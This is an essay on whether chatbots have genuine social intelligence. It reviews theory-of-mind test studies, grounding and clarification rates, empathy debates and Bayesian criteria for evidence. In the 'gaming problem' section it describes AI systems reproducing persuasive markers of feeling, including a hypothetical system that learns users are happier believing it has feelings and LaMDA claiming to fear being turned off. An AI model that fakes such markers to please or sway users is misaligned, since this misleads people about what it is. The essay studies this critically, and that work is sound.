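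Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. If a conversation is 200 tokens long and only ten tokens would be sensible at each point, there are already 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point out that the models have a limited capacity for this and produce text that isn't in their training data. A network uses the same weights for an enormous number of conversations, so it can only do well by capturing something they have in common.

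What it captures could still be shallow. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who says that language models only *interpolate*, handling cases similar to their training examples, and would fail to *extrapolate* to cases for which training gave little or no support. As a claim about models in general, this has become hard to defend. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, and no training text contained that proof. Social skill could be different, because a model's proofs can be checked automatically during training, but there is no comparable check for whether a reply suited the son.

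### The robustness argument

If a model only interpolates, a small change that makes a task unfamiliar should be enough to break it. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the resulting argument as a pattern of inference:

1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capacity, which no longer best explains its successes.

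*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) compares a model that passes standard theory-of-mind tasks but fails slightly altered ones to a machine that gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but can't do 213 × 261. It would be silly to give the machine 99% for multiplication, since it has probably just memorised the times tables.

Ullman was responding to the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had found that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. Ullman changed these stories so that the usual answer became wrong, but GPT-3.5 mostly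 kept giving it.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories around seven of Ullman's eight changes, in case the originals were in newer models' training data. They tested the *reasoning models* GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. Each model answered two questions per story, for up to one point each. The last column adds up their scores.

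| Ullman's change | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong belief | Four reasoning models, points out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 7.5 |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 6.5 |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 7.5 |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 7 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 1 |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 |
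| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | 97% | 8 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | Not tested |

GPT-3.5 even changed its answer about which snack Sam loved when Ullman accidentally typed an extra space in the story about the transparent bag.

The newer models solved most of the altered stories, and reasoning seems to have helped. Claude scored 10 of 14 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. But the newer models almost completely failed the two stories in which the returning character could see where the object was. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these by picturing the scene, whereas a model would have to work out the scene from the words.

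Another explanation is that the models treat any story like Sally and Anne's as one about a false belief. In its reasoning about one of the failed stories, Claude called it a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a set of reworded Sally-and-Anne stories, on which OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the questions about false beliefs correctly but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. A model that understood what each character had seen should do well on both.

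The evidence from the altered stories is thin, however. Each change was tested with only one story, and the one with an object on top of the containers leaves out Ullman's sentence saying that the character looks around the room. Without that sentence, someone could reasonably take the question to be where he would go first. The models are also from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

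*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, also reports that simple changes to the format of theory-of-mind tests still disrupt leading models' performance. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% when Sclar and colleagues searched for difficult stories in 2025. The paper's own experiments suggest that memorised stories don't fully explain how models pass the standard tests, because two models solved false-belief stories partly with mechanisms they also used for outdated photographs and computer code.

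### Competence and performance

Grzankowski and colleagues accept the robustness argument in principle, but think people draw conclusions from it too quickly. They rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired person who makes a grammatical mistake still knows the grammar. Similarly, language models were known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the mistake reflects trouble detecting the letters more than trouble counting.

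The transparent containers may be an example of this. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story about the transparent bag one step at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which spelling out such implications fixed many of the errors on Ullman's stories. Apparently, these models could track a character's beliefs once it was clear what the character had seen.

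That is a good defence of their ability to reason about beliefs, but a weaker one of their social intelligence. Working out what other people can see is a large part of understanding them, and in ordinary life this has to be done without being told that glass is transparent.

People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although it was Noah's Ark. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a crash, and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but models have given that answer even when the riddle says the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues think both mistakes come from connecting a question too quickly with a familiar answer, and nobody concludes from the Moses mistake that people can't reason.

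They also argue that if changing the characters' names in a test is too little, because the model may have seen the original, a sceptic needs to say how much change is enough. People, too, do better on familiar kinds of problems. Ullman, by contrast, worries that any published set of alterations becomes training material. A model could then pass them all by covering more and more of the possible examples, without learning to reason about minds. He therefore thinks it is consistent to trust theory-of-mind tests for children but distrust them for language models.

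### Single successes and consistent success

*Humanity's First Exam* measures how often models fail at things they can do. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 short problems that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and made three close variants of each. They ran 18 models six times on each of the resulting 544 questions. If a model gets c of its six attempts right, its consistency score for that question is the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct:

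C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that is right five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% but a consistency score of only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores for a problem and its three variants gives the chance of getting all sixteen attempts right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When all sixteen attempts had to be right, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Most of these failures look like failures of performance rather than a lack of ability, because a model that lacked the ability would tend to fail all four versions of a problem. When one of the top twelve models failed a problem, it usually failed just one version, and failing one version barely predicted failing the others.

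Some of the errors fit better with the view that the model reproduces familiar patterns. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. People made this kind of error too. Three out of four human testers named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. People answered the original versions of the 136 problems correctly 91% of the time on a single try, which is worse than the best models, though nobody measured how consistent people were.

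The exam gives little direct evidence about social skill. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. Only 12 questions were about implied meaning or sarcasm, and none were about false beliefs. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that some model had failed, so everyday error rates should be lower.

The robustness argument still partly applies to social intelligence, because repeated failures of the same kind are evidence about what the system has learnt, even if a single failure shows little. If the system tends to answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, it will do worst with people who differ from the typical case in one important detail, such as the son who turns out to be a nurse.

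### The origin argument

The other general argument starts from where the behaviour came from. Grzankowski and colleagues call it the *etiological strategy*, after the word for the study of causes, and distinguish two versions. One says that understanding is *superfluous* as an explanation:

1. Training on human text, or the way the model computes its output, fully explains the behaviour.
2. That explanation competes with the one in terms of understanding, and is better.
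3. The behaviour is therefore no evidence of understanding.

The other says that the model's history *excludes* understanding:

1. This behaviour is evidence of understanding only in something with the right kind of history.
2. Language models don't have that history.
3. Their behaviour is therefore no evidence of understanding.

Grzankowski and colleagues answer the superfluity version by denying that the explanations have to compete. A brain scientist could explain in terms of neurons why the son's sister put her arm round him, and it would still be true that the sister did it because she saw he was upset. Training to predict text doesn't rule out understanding either, because predicting text includes many different tasks. A model could use logic to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". It could predict how a good letter to a grieving man continues by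 working out what he needs to hear.

Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt that the explanation from training is better than the hypothesis that a model has theory of mind. They argue that the explanation is simpler but fits anything a model might write, so it predicts nothing in particular. The theory-of-mind hypothesis predicts, for instance, that the model will pass other tests of the same ability. A sceptic may answer that the explanation from training predicts failures like the ones Ullman found. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from the hypothesis of shallow pattern matching, and that training on text is compatible with both that hypothesis and theory of mind.

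"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a model can't have a picture of its reader's mind because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model could learn to represent what people think and want while learning to predict their words. Post-training makes this more plausible, because it rewards the model according to an estimate of what people prefer. These points show only that such learning is possible, and researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether it has happened.

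They do think the superfluity version can work for consciousness. Human writing is full of descriptions of experience, so training on it plausibly fully explains why a chatbot might say it feels pain. The same goes for "I'm so sorry about your father", if we take it as evidence that the chatbot feels sorry. But the chatbot also held back the survival figures because of something the son wrote. If it does this reliably and for the right people, it has a skill, and training explains how it acquired that skill, much as upbringing explains how a person did.

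The origin argument is still a good reason to treat familiar kindness as weak evidence of understanding, as Bayes' rule illustrates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system that understood the son would answer him gently 95% of the time, and one that only reproduced common patterns would do so 90% of the time. A gentle answer then multiplies the odds that the system understands him by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose he mentions in passing that he calculates life expectancies for an insurance company, and the chatbot gives him the survival figures first. If the first system would do that 70% of the time and the second 10%, the odds increase sevenfold.

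## The view that the skill is real but the system does not take part in social life

Suppose the chatbot reliably gives the survival figures to men like the one who calculates life expectancies, withholds them from men who don't want them, and adjusts when someone changes his mind. On the participation view, this skill could be real, but something would still be missing because the son has confided in a system that owes him nothing. Some philosophers who start from this description think chatbots have a small place in social life, and others think they have none.

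### Social agents of a limited kind

Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that agency comes in degrees and in different kinds, whereas many theories set a single threshold for it, such as having intentions or being conscious. Anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than any driver could, so in that narrow domain a car can do more than a person. But a self-driving car may still be hopeless at the social side of driving. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance down a narrow street, while doing the same in San Francisco could alarm pedestrians.

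Symons and Abumusab take their conditions for the lowest degree of agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity, and regulate that activity by some norm. A gliding bird qualifies because it keeps adjusting its flight, but a drifting cloud does not. Symons and Abumusab think that chatbots also qualify, at the level of conversation. A chatbot is a distinct party to the exchange, influences where the exchange goes, and follows rules, such as the 23 that DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow. They conclude that a chatbot is a social agent, though not a moral agent that could deserve blame. It also has no real rank among people, even if it plays the part of an assistant.

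*LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, a later paper by one of the two, AbuMusab, treats the ability to converse as sufficient for being a social agent. The system has to give relevant replies for a reasonable length of time, including to things nobody prepared it for, and a success rate of about 70% would probably be enough. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 can recognise hints. For example, if John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party and she says she has to babysit, she means no. GPT-4 interpreted such replies correctly 84% of the time, compared with 86% to 92% for people.

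The weakest part of this case is the condition about norms. Bacteria regulate themselves in ways that keep them alive, whereas Sparrow's rules came from DeepMind, and nothing happened to Sparrow if it broke one. Barandiaran himself reached the opposite conclusion when he applied the conditions to ChatGPT. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), he and Almendros argue that ChatGPT, which they call a library that talks, doesn't produce or maintain itself, doesn't generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions.

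In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) look for a middle ground between using a tool and dealing with a person. They suggest that future language models might be "junior participants" in *asymmetric joint actions*, which two parties do together although one brings much less understanding. For example, a father and his two-year-old can put away toys together even though the child could not have organised it.

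Standard theories of joint action require both partners to intend the shared result and to know that the other does too. *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (Strasser, 2024) sets lighter requirements. Each partner must be able to anticipate what the other will do next, which may not require explicit reasoning about beliefs. The interaction must also involve a minimal sense of commitment, but in the most minimal case only the human has it. For example, a user who expects the chatbot to keep explaining until he understands meets the commitment requirement.

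A man who relies on his alarm clock, like someone who relies on a chatbot, has an expectation that the machine doesn't share. The only reason not to treat the clock as a partner is that it anticipates nothing, so the case for treating a chatbot as one depends almost entirely on how well it anticipates people. A chatbot that anticipates people well has some of the skill that the capability reading describes, but it still has no commitment of its own.

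### Language with something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reject even a junior role for language models. They belong to the *enactive* tradition in cognitive science, which understands the mind as something living creatures do in dealing with the world. They argue that inflated claims about language models rest on the assumptions that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. For them, language is a way of acting. It is *embodied*, because people speak with gestures, faces and tones of voice. It is *participatory*, because speakers shape the conversation together and no one fully controls it. It is also *precarious*, because it can go wrong and the people involved have something to lose.

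They illustrate this with *algospeak*, the coded vocabulary that people use on social media to get past automatic moderation. Someone who wants to discuss suicide may write "unalive" because the platform might hide a post containing the word "suicide". A language model can learn what "unalive" means, but it has never risked losing an audience by writing "suicide".

The argument from embodiment is the least convincing for social intelligence, since Harnad's pen-pals can understand each other well without ever meeting. Birhane and McGann could reply that both pen-pals still have bodies and know what it is like to be ill or tired. That is a reason to expect a chatbot to misunderstand people, but we can check whether it does. Such a check would not answer the argument from precariousness, because a chatbot that never misunderstood anyone would still have nothing to lose.

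Zebrowski and McGraw (2022) take a less strict view in *Carving Up Participation*. They also think accounts of social understanding have neglected the interaction itself, but they allow for degrees of asymmetrical sociality between people and artificial systems.

### How speakers build common ground

Participation leaves some evidence in a transcript. *Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation all know, and know the others know, so they can take it for granted. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treated an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground. If the listener accepts the proposal, both parties can build on it.

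Speakers also have to notice when they have taken too much for granted. In one of Sterken and Kirkpatrick's examples, Alice says that she saw John at the library, and Bob replies that studying won't help John with tomorrow's exam. Alice explains that John was reading a novel. Her correction is a *repair* because it removes a false assumption Bob introduced. Speakers can also prevent such mistakes by asking first. If the son writes "How long will it take?", he could mean the operation, the test results or the recovery. A doctor would probably ask which he meant, then confirm it before answering.

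Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models do this. They sampled 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. They then used GPT-4 to classify both versions. A *clarification* checks what the other person meant, a *follow-up* asks for more information, and an *acknowledgement* only signals understanding, like "I see". The table gives the percentage of messages of each kind, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

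| | Emotional support | English lessons | Charity appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 3.1 / 0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0 |
| Follow-up | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |

On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to do any of these things. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". Her teacher asked whether she meant a head girl, but GPT-3.5 congratulated her and remarked on the responsibility.

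The figures probably exaggerate the gap in acknowledgements. Shaikh and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if the message did nothing else, and chatbots rarely send a message that just says "I see". The gap in clarifications is harder to dismiss. GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5 in the emotional support conversations, and only 0.4% of its messages contained clarifications.

The researchers suspected that the cause was training on people's preferences, since raters may prefer getting an immediate answer to being asked a question. In the emotional support conversations, a version of the Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20% of its messages before this training and 16% afterwards, although the margins of error overlap. Its acknowledgements increased from 12% to 19%. Its timing of each of the three things also matched the human supporters' timing less closely. When the researchers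 tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 with a better prompt, follow-ups rose to 42%, well above the human rate, while clarifications reached only 1.2%. A chatbot that asks questions at the wrong moments hasn't learnt to build common ground.

Later studies found similar problems. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), by Shaikh and researchers at Microsoft, examined logs of conversations with assistants. The models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up. Misunderstandings early in a conversation also predicted breakdowns later. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces, partly because the models guessed too early and then relied on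 their guesses. The models in both studies are old, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

### The CONTEXT-ALIGN criteria

Asking questions is only one part of managing a conversation. Sterken and Kirkpatrick propose eleven criteria for a good conversational partner, which they call CONTEXT-ALIGN. The table's middle column applies each criterion to the son's conversation, and the last column summarises their complaints about the systems of early 2025.

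| Criterion | What the chatbot should do for the son | Their complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Context-sensitive words | Work out whom "he" refers to | Can fail once earlier text is out of reach |
| 2. Common ground | Keep track of what they have both accepted | Undermined, because users can't build it jointly with the system |
| 3. Conversational score | Register his correction as a correction | Needs to check its interpretation more |
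| 4. Topic and structure | Remember which question they are discussing | Can drift once earlier text is out of reach |
| 5. Accommodation | Accept a clarification without starting again | Should query unclear or contradictory instructions |
| 6. Implied meaning | Recognise that "Is it bad?" may be a plea for reassurance | Can take rhetorical questions literally |
| 7. Ethics and tact | Be honest without listing every risk | Applies general rules too rigidly |
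| 8. Separate contexts | Keep his grief out of his work emails | Violated |
| 9. Breakdowns | Point out when they are at cross purposes | No separate verdict |
| 10. Transparency | Explain what it has assumed about him | Users can't tell which cues it has used |
| 11. Memory | Remember him next month | Undermined, because the relationship can't develop |

Sterken and Kirkpatrick's clearest criticism concerns the eighth criterion. *Context collapse* happens when audiences with different expectations merge into one. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael adapted his speeches to Black and white audiences until radio and television made him address both at once. Sterken and Kirkpatrick think developers cause a similar collapse by training a model to follow the same norms in every conversation. A chatbot tends to use the same corporate manner in casual and formal settings, whereas a professor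 can joke about herself at dinner and be formal in a lecture.

Critics exaggerated, even at the time, when they claimed that users couldn't get a model to be sarcastic without a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to defeat its training. Users could usually just ask, and since August 2025 ChatGPT has offered a cynical personality as a setting. The critics' better argument is that a chatbot's user often has to describe the audience, purpose and style in advance, whereas two people in conversation work out the right tone as they go along.

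### Three hard cases

Critics of chatbots name several things that taking part in social life might require. For each one, we can look for a person who lacks it and ask whether that person is still socially intelligent.

The first is commitment, which gives others the right to complain if you don't do what you said. Medical schools hire actors to play patients, and a good actor adapts to the student, perhaps by becoming guarded when the student is abrupt. If she promises in character to take her tablets, the student has no right to complain when she doesn't. She can therefore show a great deal of social skill without being committed to what she says.

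But she is still accountable for playing the part properly, and the school can stop hiring her if she doesn't. A chatbot's mistakes are someone else's responsibility. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. That commitment was the airline's. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him.

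Having interests of one's own seems less important when we consider a professional negotiator, who pursues a client's interests. She may not care who ends up owning the factory she is negotiating over, and the client may have hired her partly for that detachment. She usually has a fee and a reputation at stake, but if she took her last case for free the day before she retired, she should still negotiate as well as ever. Her stake in the result matters mainly because it gives the other side a reason to trust her, since lying would harm her.

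Birhane and McGann could answer that she developed her skill during a career in which she had plenty to lose. People may learn to negotiate this way, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way. A system that negotiated just as well without ever having had a stake would show that the skill doesn't require one, though the system would still lack what made her trustworthy.

The importance of a lasting relationship is harder to judge. The British musician Clive Wearing lost the ability to form lasting new memories after a brain infection in 1985, but he still greeted his wife joyfully whenever she came into the room. Their relationship survived partly because it began before his illness and partly because she could remember what he forgot.

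People with amnesia can even build some new common ground. In 2006, Duff and colleagues had people with severe amnesia repeatedly describe abstract shapes to someone they knew well. The pairs settled on shorter and shorter names for the shapes, much as healthy pairs did. Dealing with a particular partner had changed something in these people, even though their memory for new events was very poor. A chatbot with a memory feature is in almost the opposite position, because it has an accurate record of earlier conversations but its weights haven't changed.

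These cases suggest that someone can deal well with the person in front of them without being committed to what they say, having a stake in the outcome or remembering earlier meetings. However, the actor, the negotiator and Wearing all still have a place in social life, because people can hold them responsible, rely on them or love them. A chatbot might lack all of these at once, and none of the three cases shows what would be left.

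### Does empathy need feeling?

Some critics think AI systems can't take part in social life because they lack feeling. In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò accept that young children and animals are quasi-social, because emotions help them connect with others despite their limited reasoning. They argue that chatbots have no emotions, and so can act with a purpose but can't enter into social relations.

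Whether empathy needs feeling depends on the kind of empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what someone feels, and *affective empathy* is sharing the feeling. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies with autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about other people's distress but had no particular difficulty working out what others thought. The autistic boys did have difficulty with this, but their emotional responses were similar to those of other boys.

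A person with little affective empathy can therefore understand others well. He may use this understanding to cheat them, like Thorndike's confidence man. Or he may be a considerate doctor who has learnt what frightened families need and believes they should have it. It would be strange to say that this doctor has no social intelligence, although his patients might be disappointed to learn that he feels nothing for them.

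The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argued in 2022 that feeling contributes to understanding. A doctor's emotional response to a patient directs her attention to what matters to that patient, and without it she wouldn't know what to look for. This is a claim about skill, so it could turn out to be false of chatbots. If a system regularly identified what was troubling people, it would have some other way of directing its attention.

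The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that receiving empathy shows that someone has chosen to care about you, because empathy takes time and effort and people can't give it to everyone. A chatbot's warmth doesn't show this, because the chatbot offers the same warmth to everyone without giving anything up. On this view, even a perfectly judged reply from a chatbot could fail to give the son what a friend's clumsy reply would have given him.

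Michael Inzlicht and colleagues defended empathic AI in an article published online the same year. They emphasised that people tire of empathising and favour those who resemble them, while a chatbot does neither. Their main interest was whether people feel understood, and people often rate chatbots' replies as highly empathetic. The son benefits if he feels less alone at three in the morning, whether or not the chatbot shares his distress.

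Perry and Inzlicht are largely addressing different questions, since Perry is concerned with what the son's comfort means and Inzlicht with whether he gets it. Their dispute gives no reason to deny that chatbots have cognitive empathy. If chatbots feel nothing, it does give a reason to deny that they care about the son, and this is one of the points where the argument depends on a view about consciousness.

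Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, regard chatbots as simulations of social agents and think that living well with them takes the skill of telling them apart from real ones. On their view, a considerate person should listen when a colleague asks for better treatment, but should pause before responding in the same way to a chatbot that produces the same words. This is sensible advice for users, but it assumes that chatbots' sociality is only simulated and provides little independent support for that view.

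### What memory and tools could add

Some of what these systems lack depends on the product rather than the model inside it. Developers can add memory and *agent tools*, which let a model take actions such as sending an email or setting a reminder.

Memory could supply some of what a lasting relationship needs, but Sterken and Kirkpatrick think it creates a dilemma. A chatbot that remembers too little may ask a user about his father's treatment after the father has died, while one that remembers too much may mention the death when the user only wants help with a joke for a colleague's leaving card. A larger context window, which lets the model process more text at once, doesn't solve this, because the model still has to pick out what is relevant.

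A memory can also be wrong. *LCAM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in conversations with AI, includes cases in which a system carries forward an interpretation that the user never endorsed. If the software wrongly noted that the son was emotionally fragile, every later conversation could start from that mistake. He would need to be able to see and correct the note, just as Alice corrected Bob.

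A chatbot that writes "I'll ask how you are on Friday" can't do so if it only runs when someone sends it a message, but a scheduling tool could let it keep that commitment. The company would still be accountable, as Air Canada was, unless the law changed. This might not matter much to the son if the company took responsibility when things went wrong, since people also deal with junior employees who can't be held fully responsible for what their employer promises.

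Interests are harder to add. A developer could give an agent a budget and a public rating, and let people refuse to deal with it if its rating fell. The agent might then protect its reputation much as the negotiator protects hers, and people would have a similar reason to trust it. Strasser and Schwitzgebel could count this as a step towards fuller participation. Birhane and McGann could reply that only the agent's owner had anything to lose.

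## What evidence could tell the readings apart

Both the capability reading and the pattern reading predict a gentle reply to the son, so observing one does little to distinguish them. Researchers need results that are likely on one reading and unlikely on the other.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how well a result does this. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. By Bayes' rule, observing the result multiplies the odds by this ratio:

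odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | capability reading) / P(result | pattern reading)

The table below uses invented numbers and starts from even odds, so each reading begins with a probability of 50%.

| Result | Probability on the capability reading | Probability on the pattern reading | Likelihood ratio | Capability reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot matches the son's tone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
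| It fails to match his tone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 33% |
| It passes a harder test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| It fails the harder test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% |

A matched tone barely changes the odds, while passing the harder test brings them to 4 to 1. Ten matched tones would multiply the odds by only about 1.7 even if they were independent evidence, and they aren't, because a single habit could produce all ten.

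In a real study, researchers would have to estimate these probabilities. For the pattern reading, they could write a program that chooses its replies from keywords alone and count how often it passes. That rate would be a minimum, since a language model can pick up much subtler patterns. For the capability reading, they could give the test to people. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) recommends measuring how well people do instead of assuming that they get everything right. Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered false-belief stories, although language models did much worse still.

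### The gaming problem

Scientists can't ask a crab whether it is in pain, so they look for *markers* of pain, such as nursing a wound or avoiding a place where the animal was hurt. Each marker makes pain more probable. In an essay republished by York University's news site YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that this method faces what they call the *gaming problem* when applied to AI. A system that has learnt from human behaviour can reproduce the markers that persuade people without having whatever those markers normally indicate.

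One of their examples is LaMDA, the Google chatbot, which told an engineer that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". Those words would be evidence of fear if a person said them. But LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so they are very weak evidence when LaMDA produces them. Another example is a robotic patient that researchers at Imperial College London built for training doctors. When a doctor presses on it, it registers the pressure and displays a pained expression modelled on a typical human response, so the expression shows only that someone pressed it.

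An AI system can game the evidence without intending to deceive anyone. Andrews and Birch imagine a system whose objective is to satisfy users and which learns that they are happier when they believe it has feelings. Octopuses and crabs don't raise this problem because they haven't learnt from human data what people find convincing.

Gaming is a more limited threat to evidence of social intelligence than to evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel, which is the essay's subject. A chatbot can easily learn to write "I can tell you're worried", and raters may reward it for seeming perceptive. But to keep telling each new person what they need to hear, a system has to choose the right things to say, whereas a robot can grimace without being in pain. Gaming therefore does more damage to evidence that a system understands people than to evidence that it acts well towards them.

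Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem with the mirror test. Researchers put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show the animal its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. But an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test could still be a good one for animals.

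This is why Hu and colleagues separate two questions about theory of mind: whether a model reaches the same conclusions as people about what someone believes or wants, and whether it does so by the same computation. They think most of the favourable evidence about language models concerns conclusions and most of the unfavourable evidence concerns computation, so both sets of evidence could be correct. They would like future tests to concentrate on computation.

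That would help with gaming, but settling the dispute doesn't require the system to use the *human* computation. If a system worked out what the son wants by a method that no person uses, that would still contradict the pattern reading, according to which nothing in the system's computation amounts to a grasp of him.

Andrews and Birch also want to look for deep features that a system can't game, but they think theories of consciousness aren't ready to identify them. Researchers who study social intelligence are in a better position, because cognitive scientists have explicit models of how people understand each other. According to one of these, *inverse planning*, we assume that people act sensibly given what they believe and want, so we work backwards from their actions to their beliefs and desires. If a man crosses the road whenever he sees a dog, we infer that he wants to avoid dogs.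 Researchers can therefore check whether a language model represents people's beliefs and desires and uses them in this way.

### Saying in advance what would count

A sceptic could use the gaming problem to dismiss every result. Gilestro designed the concession test to prevent this. He asks sceptics to imagine that language models keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts at theory of mind, mathematics and predicting their own performance. At what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The answer has to be a criterion that meets three conditions:

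- **Operational:** someone could run the test and measure the outcome. "Genuine understanding" doesn't qualify unless the sceptic says how to detect it.
- **Consistent:** the same result would count as evidence of the ability in a person or an animal.
- **Fixed in advance:** the sceptic chooses the criterion before the results arrive, and changes the verdict if the system meets it.

Researchers could recruit a few hundred people who have questions about a diagnosis and privately ask each which facts they would rather not hear. A sceptic could agree to concede if a chatbot answered the participants' questions while avoiding those facts as often as experienced nurses did. Another sceptic might reasonably object that pattern matching would be enough to pass, but would then have to propose a harder test.

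A criterion can meet all three conditions and still hardly separate the readings, as "It matches the user's tone" does. A useful criterion also needs a high likelihood ratio.

In 2023, Floridi denied that AI is intelligent, partly because language models failed at simple mathematics and couldn't pass Turing's test. Models have since overcome several of the failures he listed, and Gilestro complains that Floridi then switched his criteria from performance to mechanism and kept the same verdict. Floridi could reply that the failures only illustrated a conclusion he held on other grounds.

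Defenders of the capability reading should also say what would change their minds. Gilestro suggests that, with so much evidence already available, we should ask which failures would justify a lower opinion of a system. If someone excuses every failure as a lapse in performance, no evidence can count against their view either.

### Five tests and how they could mislead

One promising test is to check whether a language model contains a *user model*, which is information that represents the person it is talking to and affects its replies. Researchers can look for one with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read a property, such as the user's age, from the language model's internal activity. They can then change that activity directly, a *causal intervention*, and see whether the reply changes. The table compares what the two readings predict for this test and for four others that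 use only conversation.

| Test | Capability reading | Pattern reading |
|---|---|---|
| The same words from a different person | What the system says and chooses to do changes to suit the new person | The reply hardly changes, or changes to fit a stereotype |
| The same person in different words | The tone may change, but the decisions about what to tell him don't | The decisions change with the wording |
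| A convention invented during the conversation | The system uses it, extends it and explains it to anyone who missed it | The system copies it, but slips back into the ordinary meaning or uses it with people who can't know it |
| A choice in which acting on a prediction matters | The system acts on its own prediction, even if that means doing something unusual | The system predicts correctly when asked, but then does the usual thing |
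| A direct change to the user model | Tone, content and choices all change to suit the altered picture of the user | Nothing changes, or only the vocabulary does |

The participation view is compatible with either column, because it allows for the skill to be real but doesn't require it. Evidence for or against this view would have to concern something else, such as whether the system can lose anything by letting someone down.

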